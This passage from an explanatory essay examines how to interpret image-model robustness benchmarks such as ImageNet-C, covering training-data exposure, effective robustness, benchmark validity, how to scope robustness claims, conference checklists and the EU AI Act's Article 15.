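A follow-up paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), pointed out that this deletion left millions of other drawings in the data, because it removed only near matches to test images such as a sketch of a dog. Even after the earlier team had pruned for six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

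The 2024 team therefore labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and built a set of 57 million photographs. They trained the same CLIP design on this set and on two others of equal size. The test sets in the table exclude images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
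| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 57 million random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions more than doubled when the training data included renditions, while accuracy on photographs barely changed. Since the design and the number of images were the same, the kind of image must explain the difference. The 17.8% accuracy on renditions without them in the training data may be slightly too high, because the filter was about 98% precise and could have let through around a million images that were not photographs.

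Both results can be true because a model can do well without near copies of the test images in its training data, but still benefits greatly from other images of the same kind. Searching the training data for copies of ImageNet-C pictures would therefore miss most of the relevant exposure to corruptions. For example, a model trained on noisy images of cats and cars may have learned what it needs to recognize dogs in noisy images.

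The 2024 team expects its findings to hold for other kinds of image. That is plausible for noise and blur, but models would have to be retrained to confirm it. The filtering would also be harder. A sketch is visibly different from a photograph, but almost every web photograph is slightly compressed and many are slightly soft, so someone would have to decide how much blur counts as corruption.

### Comparing models with different training data

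Effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on shifted data with a trend, seems to avoid the need for retraining, but the trend depends on which ordinary test set defines it. Taori and colleagues found that most models well above the trend had trained on much more data than ImageNet contains.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust on ImageNetV2 when the ordinary test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the ordinary test was held-out YFCC images. A model does worse on an ordinary test drawn from unfamiliar data, which lowers its expected score and makes its actual score look better by comparison.

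Shi and colleagues use both ordinary tests at once. If a model scores $x$ on one and $y$ on the other, the predicted accuracy under the shift is $\beta(x,y)$, with

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b,\qquad \mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The constants $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ come from a fit across many models. In a hypothetical example, a web-trained model scores 50% on sketches, while ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet accuracy score 30%. By the single-test method, the web-trained model has 20 points of extra robustness. If the fit that also includes its accuracy on web images predicts 49%, its extra robustness falls to one point.

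Something similar happened with 14 real models trained on LAION. Their effective robustness, averaged over four shifted test sets, fell from 5.96 points to zero when the trend was no longer based on ImageNet alone. The fit also explained 98% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, up from 22%. The 36-point advantage in the 2023 retraining study was also measured against a trend based on ImageNet alone, so some of it probably reflects that choice.

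Building a matching test set requires knowing each model's training data, and Shi and colleagues state that the method doesn't apply directly to models whose training data are private. The shifts they studied were new photographs, sketches and unusual views, and they note that the steady trend the method relies on can fail for some corruptions.

### Augmentation, post-training and closed models

Even a published list of datasets would not fully show what images a model was trained on, because developers routinely alter images during training. A phrase such as "standard augmentation" can refer to very different alterations. AutoAugment, for example, includes contrast changes and blurring. Shi and colleagues add that some developers average the weights of several trained models, which makes the training distribution of the resulting model unclear.

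Post-training, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions, can change the score again. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of open vision-language models to see what information was present at each stage. On clean photographs of dogs, a classifier trained on signals from LLaVA-NEXT's image encoder identified the breed with 90.4% accuracy. A classifier trained on the output of the language component reached only 37.5%, and the model's written answers were right 31.0% of the time.

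Chandhok and colleagues suspect the fine-tuning data, only 0.17% of which concerned dog breeds. With a larger language component, the accuracy of written answers reached 49.4%, although the accuracy available from the encoder was almost the same. Two products could therefore differ by many points on corrupted images for reasons unrelated to noise or blur in their training data. Closed models can't be probed in the same way because probing requires access to their internal signals.

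Recent results on closed models show the problem. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (August 2026) tested 14 systems on 273 questions that combine text, sound and either video or still images. They corrupted the text, sound and visuals separately and in combination. The table gives accuracy in per cent when only the visuals were heavily corrupted.

| Model | Clean | Noise | Motion blur | Defocus blur |
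|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 | 73.6 | 82.3 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.4 | 62.8 | 75.6 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.6 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 71.8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10.6 points of accuracy under noise and less than two under either type of blur. With 273 questions, an accuracy near 84% is uncertain by about four points either way. The loss under noise is therefore probably real, but the losses under blur may be due to chance.

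Google's scores don't establish that its training data contained plenty of blur and little noise, because the blur may have left enough detail to answer the questions. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus lost only 3.3 points under noise, perhaps because it had trained on noisy images or because it relied more on the text and sound. Saxena and colleagues had run into the same ambiguity with questions that a model could answer almost as well without the picture. The scores from Kang, Wu and colleagues are useful for choosing a system, but they don't show what data any of the 14 systems were trained on.

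An outsider can still look for signs of exposure to ImageNet-C's corruptions by writing new ones, matching their difficulty to ImageNet-C's on an ordinary network, as Mintun and colleagues did, and keeping them private until the test. If a closed model does much worse on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C, exposure becomes a more likely explanation. The gap would not prove exposure, since the model's design could also suit one set better than the other.

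### When exposure does not matter

A company that reads labels on moving parcels needs a model that works on images with motion blur. Training the model on such images is good practice, and a test on similar blur measures the ability the company needs. A model that scores 70% is better for the company than one that scores 60%, whatever the reason for the difference.

This reply is right as long as the test resembles the conditions of use. Mintun and colleagues' results strengthen it, because they found that networks generalise between changes that look alike, so the company doesn't need training images with exactly its own kind of blur.

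The reply is weaker if the model was trained on the test photographs themselves. ImageNet-C consists of altered copies of public images, and a model that has learned the label of a particular photograph may recognise it even when it is blurred. It would not have that advantage on the company's parcels. The 2023 retraining study found near-duplicates of only 0.14% of ImageNet's validation images in LAION-400M, a large dataset. Outsiders don't know the figure for private datasets. The company can avoid the problem by testing on its own blurred photographs.

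Whether a model was trained on similar corruptions matters when the conditions of use may change or when someone wants to draw a general conclusion from the score. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network lost most of its advantage when light JPEG compression altered the noise it had learned. A developer who expects unfamiliar corruptions, such as those from a scratched lens or a new kind of compression, needs evidence about corruptions that were not in the training data. A researcher who credits a new training method with better generalisation needs the same evidence, because a few noisy pictures in the training data could produce the same score.

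## How to state the scope of a robustness claim

The scope of a robustness claim is the set of corruptions, attackers, cameras, models and training conditions to which the stated result applies. Authors have to state what their test covered because readers of a published result may use other cameras, encounter other kinds of blur, or face attackers. If a claim is too broad, authors can either narrow the wording or add a test.

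### Construct validity

Researchers cannot measure robustness directly, so they measure a proxy, such as accuracy on ImageNet-C. Construct validity, a concept from psychology, is the degree to which a score is evidence for the property it is used to describe. The same score can be valid for one claim and not for another. For example, ImageNet-C accuracy is excellent evidence about robustness to the corruptions in ImageNet-C but very weak evidence about robustness to adversarial attacks.

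A benchmark has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same property. For example, models that do well in simulated fog should also do well in real fog. It has discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of different properties. If a fog benchmark ranks models in exactly the same order as a test on clean images, it may be measuring general image recognition and nothing specific to fog.

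A benchmark can have convergent validity without discriminant validity, or the reverse. Agnihotri and colleagues found that models' performance on simulated corruptions correlates with their performance in real bad weather. This is good convergent evidence, but it doesn't establish discriminant validity, because newer models tend to do better on every kind of image.

### What benchmark makers report

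In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often the makers of language-model benchmarks provide evidence of validity. They searched 46,114 conference papers, narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark, and had 29 experts answer the same questions about each one.

| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the property to be measured | 78.2% |
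| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with similar ones | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned properties on which researchers disagree, such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the papers had a definition that most researchers would accept. These percentages are approximate because agreement between reviewers was moderate (0.524 on 46 papers that two people reviewed, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

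Bean and colleagues ask benchmark makers to define the property precisely, state which aspects they leave out, and measure its parts separately. They apply this advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but want more clarity where people use it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning. Claims about images become too broad in the same way when people report a result on simulated noise as a result on noise in general, and then as a result on robustness.

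### Testing 56 benchmarks against one another

Desai, Truong and colleagues tested convergence and discrimination directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026). They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 17 on capabilities such as reasoning and 39 on safety topics such as bias. They grouped the benchmarks into 11 concepts, based on what each benchmark's makers said it measured. They then ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated how strongly each pair of rankings agreed. They excluded eight benchmarks from the analysis, four because the models' scores hardly differed and four because of problems with answer formats.

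Many of the safety benchmarks disagreed with others meant to measure the same thing. Rankings on two benchmarks for bias, or on two for refusing harmful requests, often had little relation to each other, and some correlations were negative. Among the capability benchmarks, reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another, so the two groups did not measure clearly different abilities.

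The format of a test also affected the rankings. Desai and colleagues estimated how much the agreement between two benchmarks depended on testing the same concept and how much on using the same answer format, such as multiple choice. A shared format had about twice the weight of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). Corruption benchmarks may have a similar problem, because ImageNet-C, ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ and ImageNet-3DCC all alter ImageNet photographs. Some of their agreement may come from the shared photographs rather than from a shared kind of robustness.

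To check a single benchmark, Desai and colleagues calculated

$$T=\overline{|\rho|}_{\text{other}}-\overline{|\rho|}_{\text{own}},$$

where $\overline{|\rho|}_{\text{own}}$ is the average strength of its correlations with benchmarks for the same concept, and $\overline{|\rho|}_{\text{other}}$ is the average for a different concept. A positive $T$ means that the other label fits better. For the accuracy score of BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, $T$ was 0.15 when the other concept was reasoning, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23.

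A BBQ question helps explain this result. In it, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

The method Desai and colleagues used has limits. A weak correlation between two bias benchmarks may mean that their makers had different but equally reasonable ideas of bias. The study also did not remove the effect of general ability, which can make unrelated benchmarks agree. Taori and colleagues had dealt with the same problem in images by measuring effective robustness. The numbers for language models don't carry over to image corruptions, but a researcher could use the same calculation to test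 whether scores on a fog benchmark agree better with accuracy in real fog or with accuracy on clean images.

### Evidence for five claims

The table lists five claims people make from corruption scores, with the minimum evidence that would support each. An adaptive attack is one the tester designs with knowledge of the model's defence.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
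| The model is accurate on the listed corruptions | A test on a fixed set of corrupted images | Corruption code, file format, image size, severities, clean accuracy, scores for each type and for the worst type |
| It handles unseen corruptions | A test on types that are absent from training and unlike the training changes | Training data and augmentations, or a statement that they are unknown; how the authors chose the new types |
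| It works in real conditions | Labelled photographs taken in those conditions | Where and when the photographs come from, how many there are, how else they differ from the clean test |
| It works with other cameras | Photographs from at least one device that supplied no training images, ideally of the same subjects | Devices, lenses, exposure settings, in-camera processing, decoding and resizing software |
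| It resists attackers | Adaptive attacks, scored by the worst result for each image | Threat model, attack methods, number of attempts |

Evidence that a model is robust to one kind of image change can't replace evidence that it is robust to another. Training methods that raised ImageNet-C scores brought no gain when Baek and colleagues varied a real camera's settings. A network that withstands random noise can also fail completely under adversarial attack.

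The file format belongs in the table because light JPEG compression removed most of the benefit of noise training in Ford and colleagues' experiment. Severity levels belong there too, along with their settings, because the same level can mean different things in different benchmarks. Saxena and colleagues took several corruption types from ImageNet-C but set new severity levels for vision-language models, so "glass blur at the lowest severity" describes different images in the two benchmarks.

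A claim that test edits were "unseen" or "held out" also needs to say whether the model could have trained on parts of them. Stimberg and colleagues reserved three kinds of image editing for testing, but one of them both changes the perspective and adds another photograph, and developers may train on each of those two edits separately. Training on either one alone improved results on the combination only slightly, so the test is still useful.

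### Averages and worst cases

Saxena and colleagues report the largest drop in accuracy across all 133 settings because an average can hide a failure. Since the largest drop alone can make a rare failure look typical, they also report the severe-failure rate, which is the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. The table gives their results for three models on MMBench, with the rate converted to a number of settings.

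| Model | Clean accuracy | Largest drop | Severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 26.3 points | 5 of 133 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 33.9 points | 6 of 133 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 30.5 points | 13 of 133 |

Molmo2-8B has a larger worst drop than InternVL3.5-4B but fewer than half as many severe failures. Enlarging an image caused some of the largest drops, so a developer who controls how images are resized might prefer Molmo2-8B. One who must accept whatever users upload might care more about the worst drop. Both can use the scores for each setting to decide.

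Small differences also need an estimate of uncertainty. Each accuracy comes from 869 questions, so a score near 88% is uncertain by about two percentage points either way. The gap between five and six severe failures is too small to rank the first two models.

The number of attempts an attacker can make can matter as much as the success rate of each attempt. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of fooling a model, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Reporting only the 5% would make the model look much safer than it is against someone who can keep trying.

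### Rewriting "our model is robust to noise"

Suppose researchers train a ResNet-50 on images with added Gaussian noise, test it on the stored ImageNet-C files, and get these hypothetical results. The corruption scores are averages over all five severities.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76% | 75% |
| Gaussian noise | 36% | 56% |
| Shot noise | 34% | 54% |
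| Impulse noise | 32% | 46% |
| Fog | 50% | 41% |
| All twelve types other than noise | 44% | 43% |

They write, "Our model is robust to noise." The word "robust" gives no quantity, and readers from different fields will understand it differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted in 2019 that many papers on image models had come to use "robustness" to mean adversarial robustness, while speech researchers put more emphasis on ordinary background noise. So the researchers replace the word with what they measured:

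> Our model classifies 52% of noisy images correctly.

"Noisy images" could still mean photographs taken in the dark. They name the test:

> Our model classifies 52% of images correctly on ImageNet-C's Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, averaged over five severities.

A reader can't tell whether 52% is good, or whether the model had practised on such images. The researchers add the comparison and the training:

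> Training with Gaussian noise raises a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C's three noise types from 34% to 52%.

This sentence is accurate, but it leaves out the loss on fog. A reader who wants a model for outdoor cameras would care about that loss, so it belongs in the abstract:

Training with Gaussian noise raises a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C's three noise types from 34% to 52% but lowers its accuracy on simulated fog from 50% to 41%.

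The title can be much shorter, as long as it doesn't promise more than the abstract:

> Gaussian-noise training improves accuracy on simulated image noise

The limitations paragraph then has room for the conditions that matter less to most readers and for the tests that the researchers did not run:

> We trained on Gaussian noise, so our result for Gaussian noise does not measure accuracy on an unseen corruption. Shot and impulse noise are similar to it. Impulse noise gave the lowest accuracy of the three, 46%. We used the stored ImageNet-C files, which contain light JPEG compression. We did not test photographs with real sensor noise, pictures from other cameras or adversarial perturbations, and we make no claim about them.

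The researchers could also have written, truthfully, that noise training improves average accuracy on ImageNet-C, since the average over all 15 corruption types rises from 42.0% to 44.8%. But the whole gain comes from the three noise types, and average accuracy on the other twelve falls by one percentage point. The sentence would lead many readers to expect an improvement on blur and weather.

If the researchers want to keep "noise" in the title without "simulated", they can photograph labelled objects in low light and test both networks on the pictures.

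### Why a late limitation does not repair a broad title

Most people who see a paper's title in a search result, a reference list or a news story never read its limitations section. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that people use benchmark results far beyond the conditions that produced them, and note that engineers, buyers, regulators and journalists all use the same scores for different purposes. A buyer choosing a model may see only a row in a comparison table.

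Branford and Kraft do not measure how often readers miss a qualification, but they overstate a finding in their own paper. They cite a review by Bean and colleagues, in which just under half of the papers gave no evidence of validity, and conclude that the lack of validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless". Missing evidence doesn't show that a benchmark is invalid, so the conclusion is stronger than the review supports. A title that is too broad from the start is likely to do more harm, since even specialists who write about overclaiming can widen a result in this way.

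Stating a limitation only at the end also makes the paper contradict itself. If the title says that a model is robust to noise, and a careful reader learns on the last page that nobody tested it on real noise, the reader has to work out which statement the authors mean.

A title can't list every severity and file format, but one or two words, such as "simulated" or "on ImageNet-C", usually prevent the most serious misunderstanding. The abstract can give the other details.

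### Scope statements in three papers

Hendrycks and Dietterich make clear in their abstract that their benchmark does not involve an attacker, but they also say it shows which classifiers are "preferable in safety-critical applications". Supporting that claim would require evidence from the application. A more accurate description of what the benchmark shows would be "which classifiers make fewer errors on these corruptions".

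Saxena and colleagues call their benchmark "comprehensive" in the title. When discussing earlier work, they call their focus "complementary" to research on attacks, because they study damage that occurs without an adaptive attacker. This statement is clear and useful, but it is missing from the abstract. They also say they target "naturally occurring corruptions", although a program made all the test images and some changes, such as inverted colours, seldom happen by accident. "Simulated corruptions and image-processing errors" would be more accurate. The abstract's conclusion that current vision-language models are "spatially fragile" also needs a limit, since the paper covers only 11 open models of up to 30 billion parameters.

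Of the three limitations sections, the one in Stimberg and colleagues' paper is the best on design choices. They explain that their edits do not depend on the tested model or on the kind of object in the picture, because this lets them prepare all the images in advance, and they acknowledge that this choice "limits the space of attacks". They also say in the introduction that the benchmark isn't exhaustive.

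Because the paper's title includes the word "adversarial", its abstract could have stated that a high score doesn't show that a model would resist an adaptive attacker.

### What conferences ask of authors

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete its *Paper Checklist* (2026), which first asks whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. The guidance adds that claims should reflect how far the results can be expected to generalise. Because the question covers the abstract and introduction, stating the scope correctly only at the end of the paper would not be enough. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main language-technology conferences, also has a checklist that asks authors to reflect on the scope of their claims, for example if they tested a method on only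 a few datasets.

The rules are stricter for papers that present benchmarks. In its call for papers on evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS (2026) expects authors to state which claims their work supports, under what assumptions and with what limitations. It also requires anyone submitting a benchmark suite to release the code at the same time. Releasing the code for a corruption benchmark would settle many questions about severities and file formats.

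The checklist alone puts little pressure on authors. When it introduced the checklist, NeurIPS (2021) told authors that answering "no" to a question was acceptable in some cases and was not a ground for rejection. Authors may also worry that an honest list of limits will count against them, but NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its guidelines for the same track that they should generally reward openness about limitations. Reviewers may not follow this advice.

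### Errors and attacks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also separates ordinary faults from attacks. Article 15 (full text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include many used for hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the systems themselves or their surroundings. Paragraph 5, which mentions adversarial examples by name, requires them to be resilient against unauthorised people who try to alter their use, outputs or performance.

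On a plain reading, paragraph 4 covers fog on a camera lens, and paragraph 5 covers a sticker designed to make a model misread a road sign. A company could use a corruption score as part of its evidence for paragraph 4, but not in place of the tests needed under paragraph 5.

Article 15 of the Act uses "robustness" for resilience to errors and faults, and puts attacks under "cybersecurity". Machine-learning researchers would call both robustness. A company that copies "the model is robust" from a research paper into its legal documents may therefore change the sentence's meaning.

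Article 15 of the EU AI Act names no benchmark and sets no pass mark. Companies must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The Act requires only an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, although Branford and Kraft write that it requires benchmarking of all three. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with machine-learning research. It is still unclear what score on which test would satisfy a regulator.

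As of December 2026, companies do not yet have to comply with Article 15. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, left the wording of Article 15 unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. National Law Review (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, only days before the original deadline of 2 August for many of these systems. The new dates are:

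- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, as the amended *Article 113* provides
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026)

Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Data Protection Report adds that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish technical standards, which may bring more precise tests.

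The amendment also makes the distinction between faults and attacks clearer. Some high-risk systems also fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. If such a system meets that law's conditions, the amended AI Act treats it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. But the Cyber Resilience Act leaves the accuracy and robustness requirements in place, as SpringLex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024) records. A company can therefore satisfy the law on attacks and still need separate evidence about faults. A buyer also could not tell from this kind of compliance how often a small change to an image fools the model.

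### Do narrow claims make benchmarks useless?

Someone might object that the benchmark seems to lose its purpose if authors may claim only what they measured. People use ImageNet-C because they hope accuracy on its 15 computer-generated corruptions indicates something about the world, not because they care about that accuracy for its own sake. All experimental science also generalises from the cases it tests.

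Authors should be free to draw inferences from their results, as long as they label them as inferences and give the evidence that connects them to the test. For example, a team that tests segmentation models could write: "Our model ranks first in simulated snow. In an earlier study of street scenes, scores in simulated and real snow had a correlation of 0.867, so we expect it to do well in real snow, though we have not tested this." The team could not be as confident about fog, for which the correlation was much weaker.

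Narrow results are also useful without any inference about the world outside the benchmark. A developer can use them to check whether a software update has made a model worse, find which type of corruption causes the most errors, or compare two training methods on identical images. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety, likewise concludes that benchmark scores remain useful evidence if readers pay attention to what the test measures and how people ran it.

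The objection is stronger as a point about incentives. A title about simulated noise on ImageNet-C sounds less important than one about robustness, and Branford and Kraft describe how benchmark results bring prestige and citations. An author who writes a modest title may lose readers to one who doesn't. Authors can't solve this individually, which is a good reason for conferences to check the abstract as well as the limitations section.

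### Disclosure for closed models

Researchers who test a closed model can't disclose training data they haven't seen, but most of the items in the table describe the test, and they know those details. They can report the corruption code, the severities, the score for each corruption type and the cameras they used. They can also record the format and size of the images they sent, along with the date and the model's exact version, because a company may change a model without changing its name. If the service might resize or compress images before the model receives them, they can say that too.

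One sentence about the training data is enough: "The developer has not disclosed the training data, so we do not know whether the model trained on these corruptions." Testers can still claim that the model is accurate on the listed corruptions, but not that the score shows generalisation to unseen ones. Testers who want evidence of generalisation can test the model on new, private corruptions.

Ulurmak and Kurban followed a comparable rule in their survey. They recorded each benchmark result with the dataset version and test conditions, and each attack with the target model, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. Where a paper left out these details, they kept only a narrower claim in words and did not use the number for comparisons. Anyone who writes about a closed model can follow the same rule.

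A company that develops a model can keep its training images secret and still say whether it added noise, blur or compression during training, whether it used ImageNet-C's own code, and whether it searched its data for the test photographs. These answers would reveal little to a competitor. A company that declines to give them can still publish its ImageNet-C score, but it should not describe that score as evidence that the model copes with conditions it has never seen.
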